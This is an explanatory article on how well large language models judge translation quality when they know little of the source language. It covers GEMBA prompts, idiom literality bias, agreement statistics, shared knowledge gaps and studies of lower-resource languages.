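# Large language models as judges of translation when they know little of the source language

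## What does a language model that judges translations do, and what must it know?

Machine translation evaluation measures how good an automatic translation is. Researchers have long paid people to rate translations or run a program that compares each translation with one that a human wrote. Since 2023, many have also given a large language model a passage and its translation and asked for a score. A large language model is a system, such as GPT-4, trained on vast amounts of text to answer a written request, or prompt. A model used to score translations is called a judge.

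The source is the text that someone wants translated, and the target language is the language it goes into. The candidate translation is the one the judge evaluates. A reference translation is a human translation of the same source, which the judge sometimes receives for comparison.

Judges now do well on average. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on a family of translation models, gives results from the 2026 evaluation task at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. All the judges clearly outperformed chrF, which counts shared character sequences, at telling better translation systems from worse ones. They also beat COMET, a smaller model trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. A judge can still do well on average without understanding some languages and expressions.

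### Adequacy and fluency

Translation quality has two main parts. Adequacy is how far a translation preserves the meaning of the source. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation is in the target language.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give an example of a fluent but inaccurate translation, in which the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A reader with no Italian will find nothing wrong with the English, but one who knows Italian will see that the translation changes "we" to "I" and Italian to Spanish, and adds an exclamation mark. The illustrative score for this translation is 25 percent.

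A judge can assess fluency from the target text alone, but to assess adequacy it must compare the target with the source, which it cannot do if it cannot read the source. A reference translation can only partly replace the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, use the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal may be Ravi's or Mohan's. The human translator who writes the reference may have to choose one reading, and a candidate translation that chooses the other is no less faithful, but a judge needs the source to see that both readings are possible.

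### The GEMBA prompts

Kocmi and Federmann (2023) introduced the method in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* and called it GEMBA, for GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment. In their best-known prompt, the model receives the names of the two languages, the source, the candidate translation and, optionally, a reference translation. The model returns a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"), so a single score covers both adequacy and fluency. It scores each segment (usually a sentence) separately, and the translation system's score is the average over all segments.

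Kocmi and Federmann tested the prompt on English-to-German, English-to-Russian, and Chinese-to-English translation. With GPT-4 as the judge, GEMBA agreed with professional human raters on which of two translation systems was better 89.8 percent of the time with a reference translation and 87.6 percent without one. The best trained metric in the comparison reached 85.0 percent. Two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, produced scores close to random guessing.

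Kocmi and Federmann based GEMBA on the idea that a model able to translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. Earlier work had found that GPT models translated well between languages with plenty of data but poorly for under-represented ones. By the same reasoning, the models should also be weaker judges for under-represented languages, as Kocmi and Federmann warned.

Their second version, *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), has GPT-4 list the errors in a candidate translation instead of giving a single number. GPT-4 assigns each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity (critical, major or minor). The categories come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that professional raters use. A program then turns the list into a score. In the human MQM ratings at WMT25, for instance, a minor error generally deducts one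 point and a major error five. GEMBA-MQM needs no reference translation and uses the same three worked examples for every language pair. This makes the prompt easy to apply to a new language, but it gives the model no new knowledge of that language. Kocmi and Federmann tested only high-resource languages and drew no conclusion about others.

Developers still build on these prompts. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score their translation system without reference translations. They used a variant of the prompts in which adequacy and fluency are rated separately and then averaged. When they checked this method against human ratings of 24,000 segments, with an earlier GPT model as judge, separate ratings raised agreement only from 50.6 to 51.0 percent. But separate ratings do let a developer see whether a low score reflects poor adequacy or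 poor fluency.

### An idiom, and what the judge receives with it

A Korean idiom makes the problem concrete. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, built MIDAS, a dataset of idioms in six languages with their meanings. One entry is 걸음발 타다 (*georeumbal tada*), literally "to ride the walking foot". Its recorded meaning is that a young child learns to walk for the first time. The paper includes this sentence, which a language model called Aya-Expanse-32B wrote after receiving the meaning:

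우리 막내가 걸음발을 타기 시작해서 온 집 안이 웃음바다가 되었다.

A literal translation is "Our youngest started to ride the walking foot, and the whole house filled with laughter." A correct one is "Our youngest started to walk, and the whole house filled with laughter." When Aya-Expanse-32B was not given the idiom's meaning, it used the idiom in a sentence about a woman stepping carefully around snow on the floor. A translator with the same misunderstanding might write a fluent but wrong translation, such as "Our youngest started to tread carefully, and the whole house filled with laughter."

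In one setup, called reference-free judging or quality estimation, the judge receives only the source and the candidate translation. It must then understand the Korean using only its internal knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can use without being given it in the prompt.

The user can add a reference translation so the judge can compare English with English. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses the same Qwen3.6 judge both ways, reporting GEMBA scores with a reference translation and GEMBA-MQM scores without one. Some evaluations omit the source and keep only the reference translation. Gain and colleagues call this source-free evaluation and argue that it cannot establish adequacy.

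The last option is a reference meaning, a human-written explanation of what a source expression means. Kim and colleagues added a one-line reference meaning to a prompt that asked GPT-4o to rate idiom translations from 1 to 3, where 1 meant the translation ignored the idiom or rendered it only literally. For the sentence above, the reference meaning would be that a child is learning to walk. The judge then doesn't need to know the idiom, but it must still read the rest of the Korean.

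### The steps of a judgment

In *TMU-HIT's Submission for the WMT24 Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Sato, Nakajima and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write out the steps of an evaluation. It produced a short list, which was to read the source and the translation, rate adequacy and fluency, and give a score. To judge the Korean sentence without a reference translation, it helps to divide the work into smaller steps.

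1. Read the source. The judge needs Korean grammar and vocabulary, and it has to recognise that 걸음발 타다 is a fixed expression.
2. Form its meaning. Nothing in the prompt explains the idiom. The judge either has the meaning in its internal knowledge or has to guess it from the individual words and the context.
3. Read the candidate. This takes knowledge of English, which current models have in abundance.
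4. Compare the two meanings. If step 2 produced "tread carefully", the correct translation now looks like an error and the wrong one looks right.
5. Give a score. The judge must weigh what it found and place it on the scale.

These steps describe the task and may not match the order of computation inside the model. With the basic GEMBA prompt, the user sees only the final score and cannot tell from it whether the model knew the idiom or guessed. Spelling out the steps in the prompt does not give the model knowledge it lacks. When Sato and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini on translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, the scores followed human ratings slightly less closely than with a short hand-written prompt for all four languages.

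### What can be missing

A judge may know too little of the source language as a whole. Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, is a likely case. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) lists reversed agency, in which the translation swaps who did what to whom, among the errors that readable English can hide. A judge with a poor grasp of Pali grammar cannot detect this error.

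In other cases, the judge doesn't know a particular word or idiom. It may handle ordinary Korean well and still not know the idiom 걸음발 타다. Such a gap is harder to find because the judge's scores on other sentences don't reveal it.

A judge may also lack a cultural fact. The Pali term *dukkha* has several English renderings, including "suffering" and "unsatisfactoriness", and the choice affects how readers understand Buddhist doctrine. A judge needs to know some of that doctrine, as well as the dictionary meanings, to tell a legitimate choice from a mistake. A judge can also know a cultural fact and misapply it. In one test of GEMBA-MQM, the GPT judge marked a currency error in a correct English translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price of 16.50 euros. Kocmi and Federmann suspected that it did so because the source was Czech and the Czech Republic does not use euros. Errors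 of this type, which the prompt called "locale convention", made up 32 percent of all the errors marked in a test on fifteen languages, and they removed the category.

All of these gaps are more likely in a lower-resource language, one with comparatively little text and annotated data for training models. The label is relative. Kocmi and Federmann counted Korean and Turkish among their high-resource languages, while Kim and colleagues describe both as relatively low-resource. A language can also have a large body of surviving text but few other resources. Metzger's Pali corpus contains about 725,000 words after filtering, yet Pali has few dedicated models, test sets or expert-labelled examples.

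What a judge can assess also depends on whether the language it knows poorly is the source or the target. If that language is Korean and the judge is given a translation from Korean into English, it can still assess fluency, but its assessment of adequacy is at risk. If the language is Maasai and the judge is given a translation from English into Maasai, it understands what the translation should convey but may be unable to read the result, so its assessments of both adequacy and fluency are in doubt. Poor agreement with people in the second case therefore doesn't show how well the judge would do in the first.

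Much of the published evidence concerns target languages that the judge knows poorly. In the WMT25 task that Lavie and colleagues describe, thirteen of the sixteen language pairs start from English, including those into Maasai and Bhojpuri, and the other three start from Czech or Japanese. Pali into English is a rarer case in which the judge knows little of the source language. Some reports don't specify whether the poorly known language was the source or the target. Kocmi and colleagues, for example, found that one stage of training made their system worse on a few low-resource languages, and they blamed the weakness of the judge that supplied the training signal.

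### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a judge by having people rate the same translations and measuring how closely the two sets of scores match. The invented scores below show how the usual measures work. Translation A is the correct English version of the Korean idiom sentence, which this judge does not understand. The other four translate ordinary sentences.

| Translation | Person | Judge |
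|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 95 |
| C | 60 | 90 |
| D | 40 | 80 |
| E | 20 | 65 |

Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two columns. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For each translation, we subtract the person's average (60) from the person's score and the judge's average (81) from the judge's score, then multiply the two differences. The products add up to 700. Dividing 700 by the square root of 4,000 × 570, where 4,000 and 570 are the two sums of squared differences, gives a correlation of 0.46.

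Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. The person's order is A, B, C, D, E and the judge's is B, C, D, A, E. The two ranks differ by three for A, by one for B, C and D, and by zero for E, so the squared differences (d²) add up to 12. With n translations and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), so the correlation here is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

Kendall correlation compares translations in pairs. Five translations make ten pairs, and the person and the judge agree on which is better in seven of them. The three disagreements all involve A. Kendall's tau is agreements minus disagreements, divided by their total, which is again (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Without A, Spearman and Kendall would both be 1 and Pearson would be 0.98.

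The kappa statistic compares categories instead of scores and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a score of 70 or more means "acceptable". The person accepts A and B, and the judge accepts everything except E. They agree on three of the five translations, or 0.6. Given how often each of them accepts, chance would produce agreement of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Kappa is (0.6 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), about 0.29. Which faults show up depends on the measure. The disagreements are now C and D, where the judge is too generous, while the fault in A is missed because both accept it.

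Ties also cause trouble, because judges often give different translations the same score. In the reference-free GEMBA test, about 60 percent of GPT-4's scores were exactly 95. An older version of Kendall's tau counts a tie by the judge as a disagreement whenever the person has a preference. If the judge above had given B and C the same score, tau would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Newer versions adjust for ties. Kocmi and Federmann point out that a few extreme values can dominate the Pearson correlation, especially in a small sample.

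Correlation measures can differ widely on real data, so a correlation means little unless the report names the measure. For English into Gujarati, a weak target, Sato and colleagues compared single scores from GPT-4o mini with human ratings and found a Pearson correlation of 0.50, a Kendall correlation of 0.34 and a Spearman correlation of 0.21. Averaging twenty scores per translation raised Spearman to 0.45 and left Pearson almost unchanged.

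A report of how well a judge performs should also give the level at which researchers measured it. The 87.6 percent for reference-free GEMBA is a system-level figure, which compares averages over many segments, so errors on single sentences can cancel out. On individual segments, the same judge's Kendall correlation with human raters was 0.31 for English into German and 0.41 for Chinese into English.

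## How does a gap in the judge's knowledge become a wrong score?

A judge that doesn't know an expression still returns a score. The basic GEMBA prompt gives it no way to answer "I can't tell".

Without a reference translation, a judge has to work out the right answer before it can check someone else's. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models this mathematically. If a question has *k* possible answers and the judge can only guess, picking the right one 1/*k* of the time, the model predicts that the judge's verdicts on other people's answers will be no better than chance. The model applies to tasks with a single right answer. A sentence usually has many good translations, and the candidate translation contains clues to what the source means, so a judge of translations may do a little better than the model predicts.

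Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that GPT-4o was a less reliable judge on questions it had answered wrongly itself. They collected 1,200 answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, had people label each as correct or incorrect, and asked LLM judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. In one condition, GPT-4o first wrote its own answer and used it as the reference. Its agreement with the human labels was high on questions it had answered correctly, with a kappa of 0.86, but kappa fell to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly.

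### What a judge can fall back on

A judge may be able to read all of the earlier Korean sentence about the child who learns to walk except the idiom 걸음발 타다. It can still use the individual words, the quality of the English, and its general sense of what is likely.

If the judge relies on the individual words, it scores the literal translation about riding the walking foot too high, because that translation looks accurate. It scores the correct translation, "Our youngest started to walk", too low because the riding and the foot seem to be missing.

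A judge that relies on fluency makes different mistakes. The "tread carefully" translation is wrong, but it may score well just because it is good English. A clumsy but accurate version, such as "Our smallest one has begun the walking and all the house became laughter", loses more points than it should, because the judge cannot give it credit for getting the meaning right.

Plausibility is often a good guide, because babies do start to walk and families do laugh when it happens. But "Our youngest started to tell jokes, and the whole house filled with laughter" is just as plausible, and it is wrong. A judge that relies on plausibility can also mark down a correct translation because it says something unexpected. That is probably why the GPT judge described earlier objected to a price in euros in a text translated from Czech.

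A judge may use all of these at once. The score doesn't show which ones it used, so researchers have to infer this from the kinds of translation it scores too high or too low.

### Literal translations of idioms

Literality bias is the tendency to score a word-for-word rendering of an idiom above one that conveys its meaning. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, measured it with 163 sets, each containing an English sentence with an idiom, a literal translation and an idiomatic translation. Spanish has 38 sets, French has 20, and Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish have 15 each. They used an idiom only if the target language had a ready equivalent with different wording. They also made 1,200 passages for each language by joining two to five sentences at random.

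One of the English sentences is "I tried reading the instructions, but it's all Greek to me." A Greek reader would take a literal translation to mean that the instructions are in Greek. The idiomatic translation uses the Greek expression, in which the instructions seem to be in Chinese.

Marmonier and colleagues tested eleven trained metrics from the COMET and MetricX families and ten judges from three families of openly available models, Qwen-3, Gemma-4 and OLMo-3. The judges scored each translation with a GEMBA-style prompt and no reference translation. For each language, the researchers divided the average score of the literal translations by the average score of the idiomatic ones. A ratio above 1 means literality bias. MetricX counts errors, so the researchers inverted its ratio.

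Greek, the lowest-resource of the nine target languages, had some of the most extreme results. The table gives the Greek ratios for the judges that the researchers ran both with and without written reasoning before the score. The number in each Qwen name, and in Gemma-4-31B, is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Gemma-4-E2B and E4B are smaller models in the Gemma-4 family.

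| Judge | Greek ratio, reasoning off | Greek ratio, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.38 | 1.79 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.94 | 2.30 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2.12 | 3.24 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.44 | 1.74 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Gemma-4-31B was the only judge that preferred the idiomatic translations in all nine languages. Nine of the eleven trained metrics also favoured the literal translations in Greek. The other two, the larger versions of MetricX-24-Hybrid, preferred the idiomatic translations in every language. The Greek results are based on only 15 sentences, because the longer passages recombine the same sentences.

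The source in this study is always English, so the Greek results concern a weak target language. With reasoning on, Qwen-3-8B scored idiomatic translations higher in Spanish (0.91), French (0.95) and Chinese (0.81), so it evidently understood many English idioms. Its ratio of 2.30 in Greek is most likely due to not recognising the Greek ones. A judge that reads the Greek expression literally finds "Chinese" where the source has "Greek" and marks a mistake.

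When the judge knows little of the source language, the same habit should have the opposite effect. The judge would take the source idiom word for word, and a literal translation would match that reading exactly. This study did not test that case, and Marmonier and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other source languages. They also expect judges to do worse on rarer, more culture-specific idioms.

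#### The effect of size and training

Larger models usually did better, but the improvement was not steady. Qwen-3-0.6B had a ratio near 1 because it could not tell literal and idiomatic translations apart and gave them almost the same score. The bias towards literal translations was strong at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and weaker in larger models, though Qwen-3-32B still favoured them in Greek and, with reasoning on, in Arabic.

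Marmonier and colleagues explain the effect of size by noting that a model cannot work out an idiom's meaning from its parts. It has to have memorised the idiom, and larger models can memorise more. But the idiom must also appear in the training data. OLMo-3-32B is about as large as Gemma-4-31B, but its training covered far fewer languages, and its Greek ratio was 1.60. Among the trained metrics, the largest MetricX model's Greek ratio fell from 1.32 in the 2023 version to 0.51 in the 2024 version, with no change in size. The study covers only a few models in each family, so it cannot fully separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences in how developers built them.

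#### The effect of reasoning

In Greek, reasoning raised the ratio for every Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 judge except Gemma-4-31B. In Arabic, it moved Gemma-4-E2B from roughly neutral (0.98) to clearly biased (1.30). In Spanish, where these judges had more knowledge, reasoning tended to help, lowering Gemma-4-E4B's ratio from 0.77 to 0.71, for example. We would expect this pattern if reasoning builds on the judge's existing knowledge, right or wrong. If a judge has misread an idiom, the extra steps can lead it to find more fault with the correct translation.

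#### Passages that are partly literal

Because a ratio compares only the two extremes, Marmonier and colleagues also took 300 three-sentence passages in each language and made four versions of each, with zero, one, two or three sentences translated literally. A good judge should rank the four versions from most to least idiomatic. Kendall's tau measures how closely the judge's ranking matches this order, from 1 for the right order to −1 for the reverse.

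With reasoning on, Gemma-4-31B averaged above 0.9 in seven languages, 0.81 in Italian and 0.72 in Greek. Qwen-3-8B averaged −0.76 in Greek, close to a complete reversal. Some systems that had done well on the extremes did less well here, such as the largest MetricX-24-Hybrid model, which reached only 0.36 in Arabic and 0.39 in French.

This test also complicates the finding on reasoning, because reasoning improved Qwen-3-32B's tau in Greek from −0.75 to −0.37 while the ratio got slightly worse. Tau depends only on the order of the scores and the ratio depends on their size, so a judge can rank more passages correctly and still make larger mistakes on the others.

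All the judges in this study were open models working from a single prompt, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do. Models that have the bias may score a skilled human translation below a poor machine translation.

### Good language and wrong content

A study of Igbo, a language that about 30 million people speak in southern Nigeria, shows how a judge can assess language well and content badly. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to explain Igbo customs, proverbs and rituals in two to four sentences. The task was not translation. Some questions were in English and others in Igbo, and the models answered in the same language as the question.

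An expert linguist who is a native speaker scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria:

- Epistemic fidelity is whether the answer is factually accurate and true to the culture.
- Representational richness is how much depth and nuance the answer has.
- Linguistic quality is how fluent and grammatical it is.
- Pragmatic proficiency is how well it suits the question and the situation.

Gemini 2.0 Flash then acted as the judge and scored 1,238 of the same answers. Uzor and colleagues left out the answers Gemini had written, so that it would not score its own work.

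| Criterion | Human average | Judge average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Representational richness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Linguistic quality | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The judge and the linguist agreed closely on linguistic quality, but the judge's average score for factual accuracy was more than ten times the linguist's. Their accuracy scores differed by two points for about one answer in eight. Since the linguist hardly ever gave a 2, nearly all of these must be answers that the linguist scored 0 and the judge scored 2. Weighted kappa gives a two-point disagreement more weight than a one-point disagreement.

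When the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26 percent of its answers fully correct. Its scoring errors also suggest that fluent writing raised its scores for content. It most overrated GPT-OSS 120B, a fluent model, giving it an average of 1.11 for accuracy when the linguist gave it 0.07. It gave the two smallest models, whose Igbo often broke down into repetition, averages of only 0.23 and 0.14.

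Only one person rated the answers, so the study can't show how far another Igbo expert would have agreed. That person gave each answer the same score for richness as for accuracy, so the two criteria provide only one measure. The high agreement on language may be partly due to the broken answers, which are easy for anyone to mark down. Still, the accuracy gap is so large that it is hard to attribute to one strict rater.

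### Wrong answers that seem plausible

Studies of other tasks also find that judges are too generous when they have nothing to check an answer against. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested what each judge knew about the task, then asked it to mark open-ended answers with and without a reference answer. In all three languages tested, the judges tended to accept wrong answers without a reference answer. In the most extreme case, adding one reversed 85 percent of the verdicts. On a sample that people had also marked, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

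A gap in the judge's knowledge can have a large effect on an overall result. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), judges marked answers to numerical questions about solar cells. Qwen3-8B accepted 58 percent of the wrong answers without the answer key and 17 percent with it. Without the key, its marks gave an accuracy of 62 percent, more than twice the true figure.

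*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judges rate responses one at a time, and explains that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. Modern machine translations probably get high ratings for the same reason, since they are usually fluent. But the idiom results show that a judge without the necessary knowledge can also be too harsh, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the scores.

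### When the translator and the judge have the same gaps

How much a judge's ignorance distorts the overall result depends on which expressions it doesn't know. Suppose a model translates 200 sentences, each with a different idiom. It knows 120 of the idioms and translates those sentences correctly. It translates the other 80 idioms word for word and gets them all wrong, so its true success rate is 60 percent.

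Suppose the judge knows exactly the same idioms as the translator. It accepts the 120 correct translations. It also reads the other 80 idioms word for word, so it accepts their literal translations too and reports a success rate of 100 percent. This could happen when one model both translates and judges.

Another judge also knows 60 percent of the idioms, but its gaps are unrelated to the translator's. Of the 80 wrong translations, it knows the idiom in 48 and rejects them, and it accepts the other 32. Of the 120 correct translations, it knows the idiom in 72 and accepts them. It can't check the other 48. If it rejects half of those because they don't match the words of the source, it accepts the remaining 24. In total it accepts 72 + 24 + 32 = 128 translations, which gives a score of 64 percent.

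That is close to the true 60 percent, but the judge is wrong about 56 of the 200 translations. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the judge doesn't know 60 of the 80 idioms the translator doesn't know and 20 of the idioms the translator does know.

| Judge's gaps | Correct translations accepted (of 120) | Wrong translations accepted (of 80) | Reported success | Translations misjudged |
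|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the translator's | 120 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Mostly the same | 110 | 60 | 85% | 70 |
| Unrelated | 96 | 32 | 64% | 56 |

A plausible average can therefore hide many wrong verdicts. If the judge with unrelated gaps rejected two thirds of the correct translations it couldn't check, instead of half, it would report the correct average of 60 percent but misjudge 64 translations, because 32 wrong acceptances would cancel out 32 wrong rejections. Such errors show up in kappa, which is about 0.41 for the judge that reports 64 percent and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

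Shared gaps can also make a judge rank translators in the wrong order. Suppose a better translator gets all 200 idioms right. The judge that shares the first translator's gaps accepts the 120 it knows and half of the other 80, so it gives the better translator 80 percent, after giving the worse one 100 percent. The judge with unrelated gaps also gives the better translator 80 percent, but it gave the worse one 64 percent, so it ranks them correctly.

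Feng, Zhang and Chen reach a similar conclusion about question answering in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). They studied how researchers choose between methods for estimating a model's confidence in its answers. Their automatic grader rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Because those mistakes all went the same way, they favoured methods that assigned low confidence to correct answers, a bias that the number of mistakes alone would not have shown. The methods chosen with the grader's marks looked better than the model's own stated confidence but did worse when people marked the answers.

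The gaps of different models probably overlap in part, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often judging models make the same mistakes, though on health questions rather than translation. On 92 items that one model had misjudged, three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 56 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 28 percent.

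### Translations by the judge's own model family

If models share gaps, a judge should overrate translations by its own family. It might also overrate them because it favours a familiar style, which researchers call self-preference. *FiRE* (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 compare translations, including some by earlier versions of the same models. It suggests that a model's training on its own text makes that kind of wording seem better. A shared gap raises the score only where the family lacks the relevant knowledge, while a preference for style can raise it anywhere.

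Direct evidence that LLM judges favor their own translations is mixed. In *DiscoX* (2025), OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, while human experts ranked them third. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no bias toward its own translations on the same test. The comparison with experts is useful, but it covers only a few judges, and the o3 finding is based on one model's place in a ranking.

*M-GATE* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored how well the meaning had survived. When a judge scored its own model's output, it gave on average 0.035 points more than the mean of the other two judges' scores. Nearly all of the effect came from the Google judge. The judges compared English with English, so they barely needed to know the other language. Each judge was also measured against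 the other two, so a gap that all three shared would not have shown up.

The largest figures come from *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a system for translating classical texts in a low-resource setting. One of its two judges scored translations 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than the other in all twelve conditions, which the paper attributes to self-preference. But a more lenient judge would produce the same result. Both judges would also have to score translations by unrelated models to distinguish these explanations. Leniency would explain a difference that stayed the same, while self-preference or a shared gap in knowledge would better explain one that grew only for translations by models from the judge's own family.

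## How closely do such judges agree with people in lower-resource languages?

Gaps in a judge's knowledge matter in practice when they make its scores differ from those of people who know both languages. The few studies of translation out of lower-resource languages test this most directly, because the judge must guess at the meaning of the source text.

### Translations from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala

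*When LLMs Struggle* (Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters on eight language pairs. The lower-resource language was the source in three pairs (Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala into English) and the target in five (English into Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu). The judges scored each translation from 0 to 100 without a reference translation, and the researchers compared these scores with the average of three people's ratings.

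The table gives Spearman correlations for OpenChat-3.5, the best of the four judges on every language pair, and for CometKiwi, a trained metric from the COMET family that needs no reference translation. "Examples" are translations with human scores that the researchers added to the prompt.

| Translation | OpenChat, no examples | OpenChat, 3 to 7 examples | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian into English | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
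| Nepali into English | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Sinhala into English | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| English into Tamil | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| English into Marathi | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| English into Gujarati | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| English into Hindi | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| English into Telugu | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

CometKiwi did better on every language pair, but its training data included human ratings of translations in these same pairs. Its lead therefore reflects that training as well as any better knowledge of the languages.

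Prompt wording made a modest difference. The best prompt for the pairs into English explained what each range of scores means, using the guidelines the human raters had followed. It raised OpenChat's correlation from 0.57 to 0.62 for Estonian and from 0.42 to 0.44 for Sinhala, compared with the basic GEMBA prompt. The choice of model mattered far more. With the GEMBA prompt, Llama-2-7B reached only 0.14 to 0.17 on the three pairs into English, while OpenChat, a model of about the same size, reached 0.42 to 0.57. All four judges are small and several years old, so current ones probably do better.

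#### Tokens, names and transliteration

Sindhujan and colleagues examined whether the way the models split up text might explain the low correlations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. They compared the number of tokens with the number of words in 100 sentences per language pair, and in English the two were close. In most of the lower-resource languages, the judges' tokenizers produced many more tokens than words, while the models underlying the trained metrics produced fewer tokens than the judges did. Estonian, which uses the Latin alphabet, had a smaller gap between tokens and words than the other lower-resource languages, and it had the highest correlations.

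The pattern fits the idea that a model has trouble matching meanings when its tokenizer splits words into fragments. But the researchers did not change the tokenizer and measure agreement again, so the cause could equally be a shortage of training text, which often accompanies poor tokenization. Chinese also had many more tokens than words, yet GPT-4 judges Chinese-to-English translation well.

They also examined the 100 English-to-Tamil translations on which OpenChat's score was furthest from the human one. Here Tamil, the weak language, was the target. Incorrect terms made up 26 percent of the problems they found, names of people, places and organisations 17 percent, and syntax 15 percent. Transliteration, which means writing a word's sound in another script, accounted for only 2 percent. The sample contains no translations on which OpenChat's score was close to the human one, so it can't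 show whether names are more common in the failures than elsewhere.

### Knowing the source or knowing the target

The models agreed with people more closely on translations into English than on translations out of it, and Sindhujan and colleagues suggest that models are more proficient when English is the target. But their study tests no language pair in both directions, so differences between the languages could explain the gap. CometKiwi also did worse on the pairs out of English, even though it had trained on ratings of them. Some of those translations may be harder to judge, or their ratings harder to predict.

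Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, used FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professionals have translated into 204 language varieties. They compared both directions of every pair of varieties, for a total of 41,412 directions (204 × 203). Four judges and five trained systems scored the translations without references. The study has no human ratings. The researchers assumed instead that professional translations are good, so a reliable scorer should rate them close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

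The researchers then checked which languages each model's documentation lists as supported. The judge Qwen3-4B gave these average scores:

| Languages that Qwen3-4B supports | Average score for professional translations |
|---|---|
| Source and target | 0.85 |
| Target only | 0.65 |
| Source only | 0.41 |

The "target only" and "source only" rows cover the same language pairs in opposite directions, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing Estonian with Tamil. All nine systems gave higher scores when they supported only the target than when they supported only the source. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a scorer is especially sensitive to how well it knows the target language.

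Poor knowledge of the source language can make a judge's scores considerably less reliable. When Qwen3-4B didn't support the source language, its average score for professional translations fell from 0.85 to 0.65, a drop of a fifth of the scale. The remaining 0.65 could come from fluency alone, and the "tread carefully" mistranslation might earn a good score for the same reason. Ibrahim and colleagues tested no bad translations, so their study can't show whether the judge rewards fluent mistranslations.

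The same limitation makes lenient judges look good. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 0.62 over all directions, the 8-billion version 0.55 and the 14-billion version 0.49. The largest model is unlikely to handle the fewest languages, so these differences probably have more to do with strictness than with language ability. Low scores are easier to interpret. In 18 percent of directions, even the most lenient of the nine systems gave professional translations an average below 0.5, so a user who filtered translations with it would risk discarding good ones.

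### Chinese idioms

Even a language with plenty of training data can contain expressions that are hard to judge. The Chinese idiom 明日黄花 literally means "tomorrow's yellow flower" and refers to something outdated. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) used nine systems to produce 900 English translations of Chinese passages containing idioms. Three people who knew both languages assessed the idiom in each translation. GPT-4, the best system, made an error in 28 percent of cases.

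Yang and colleagues compared these assessments mainly with word-overlap measures and trained metrics, so most of their evidence is not about prompted judges. When the metrics scored the whole translation, their Pearson correlations with the human assessments were 0.27 to 0.39 for those that used a reference translation and 0.09 to 0.15 for those that used only the source and the translation.

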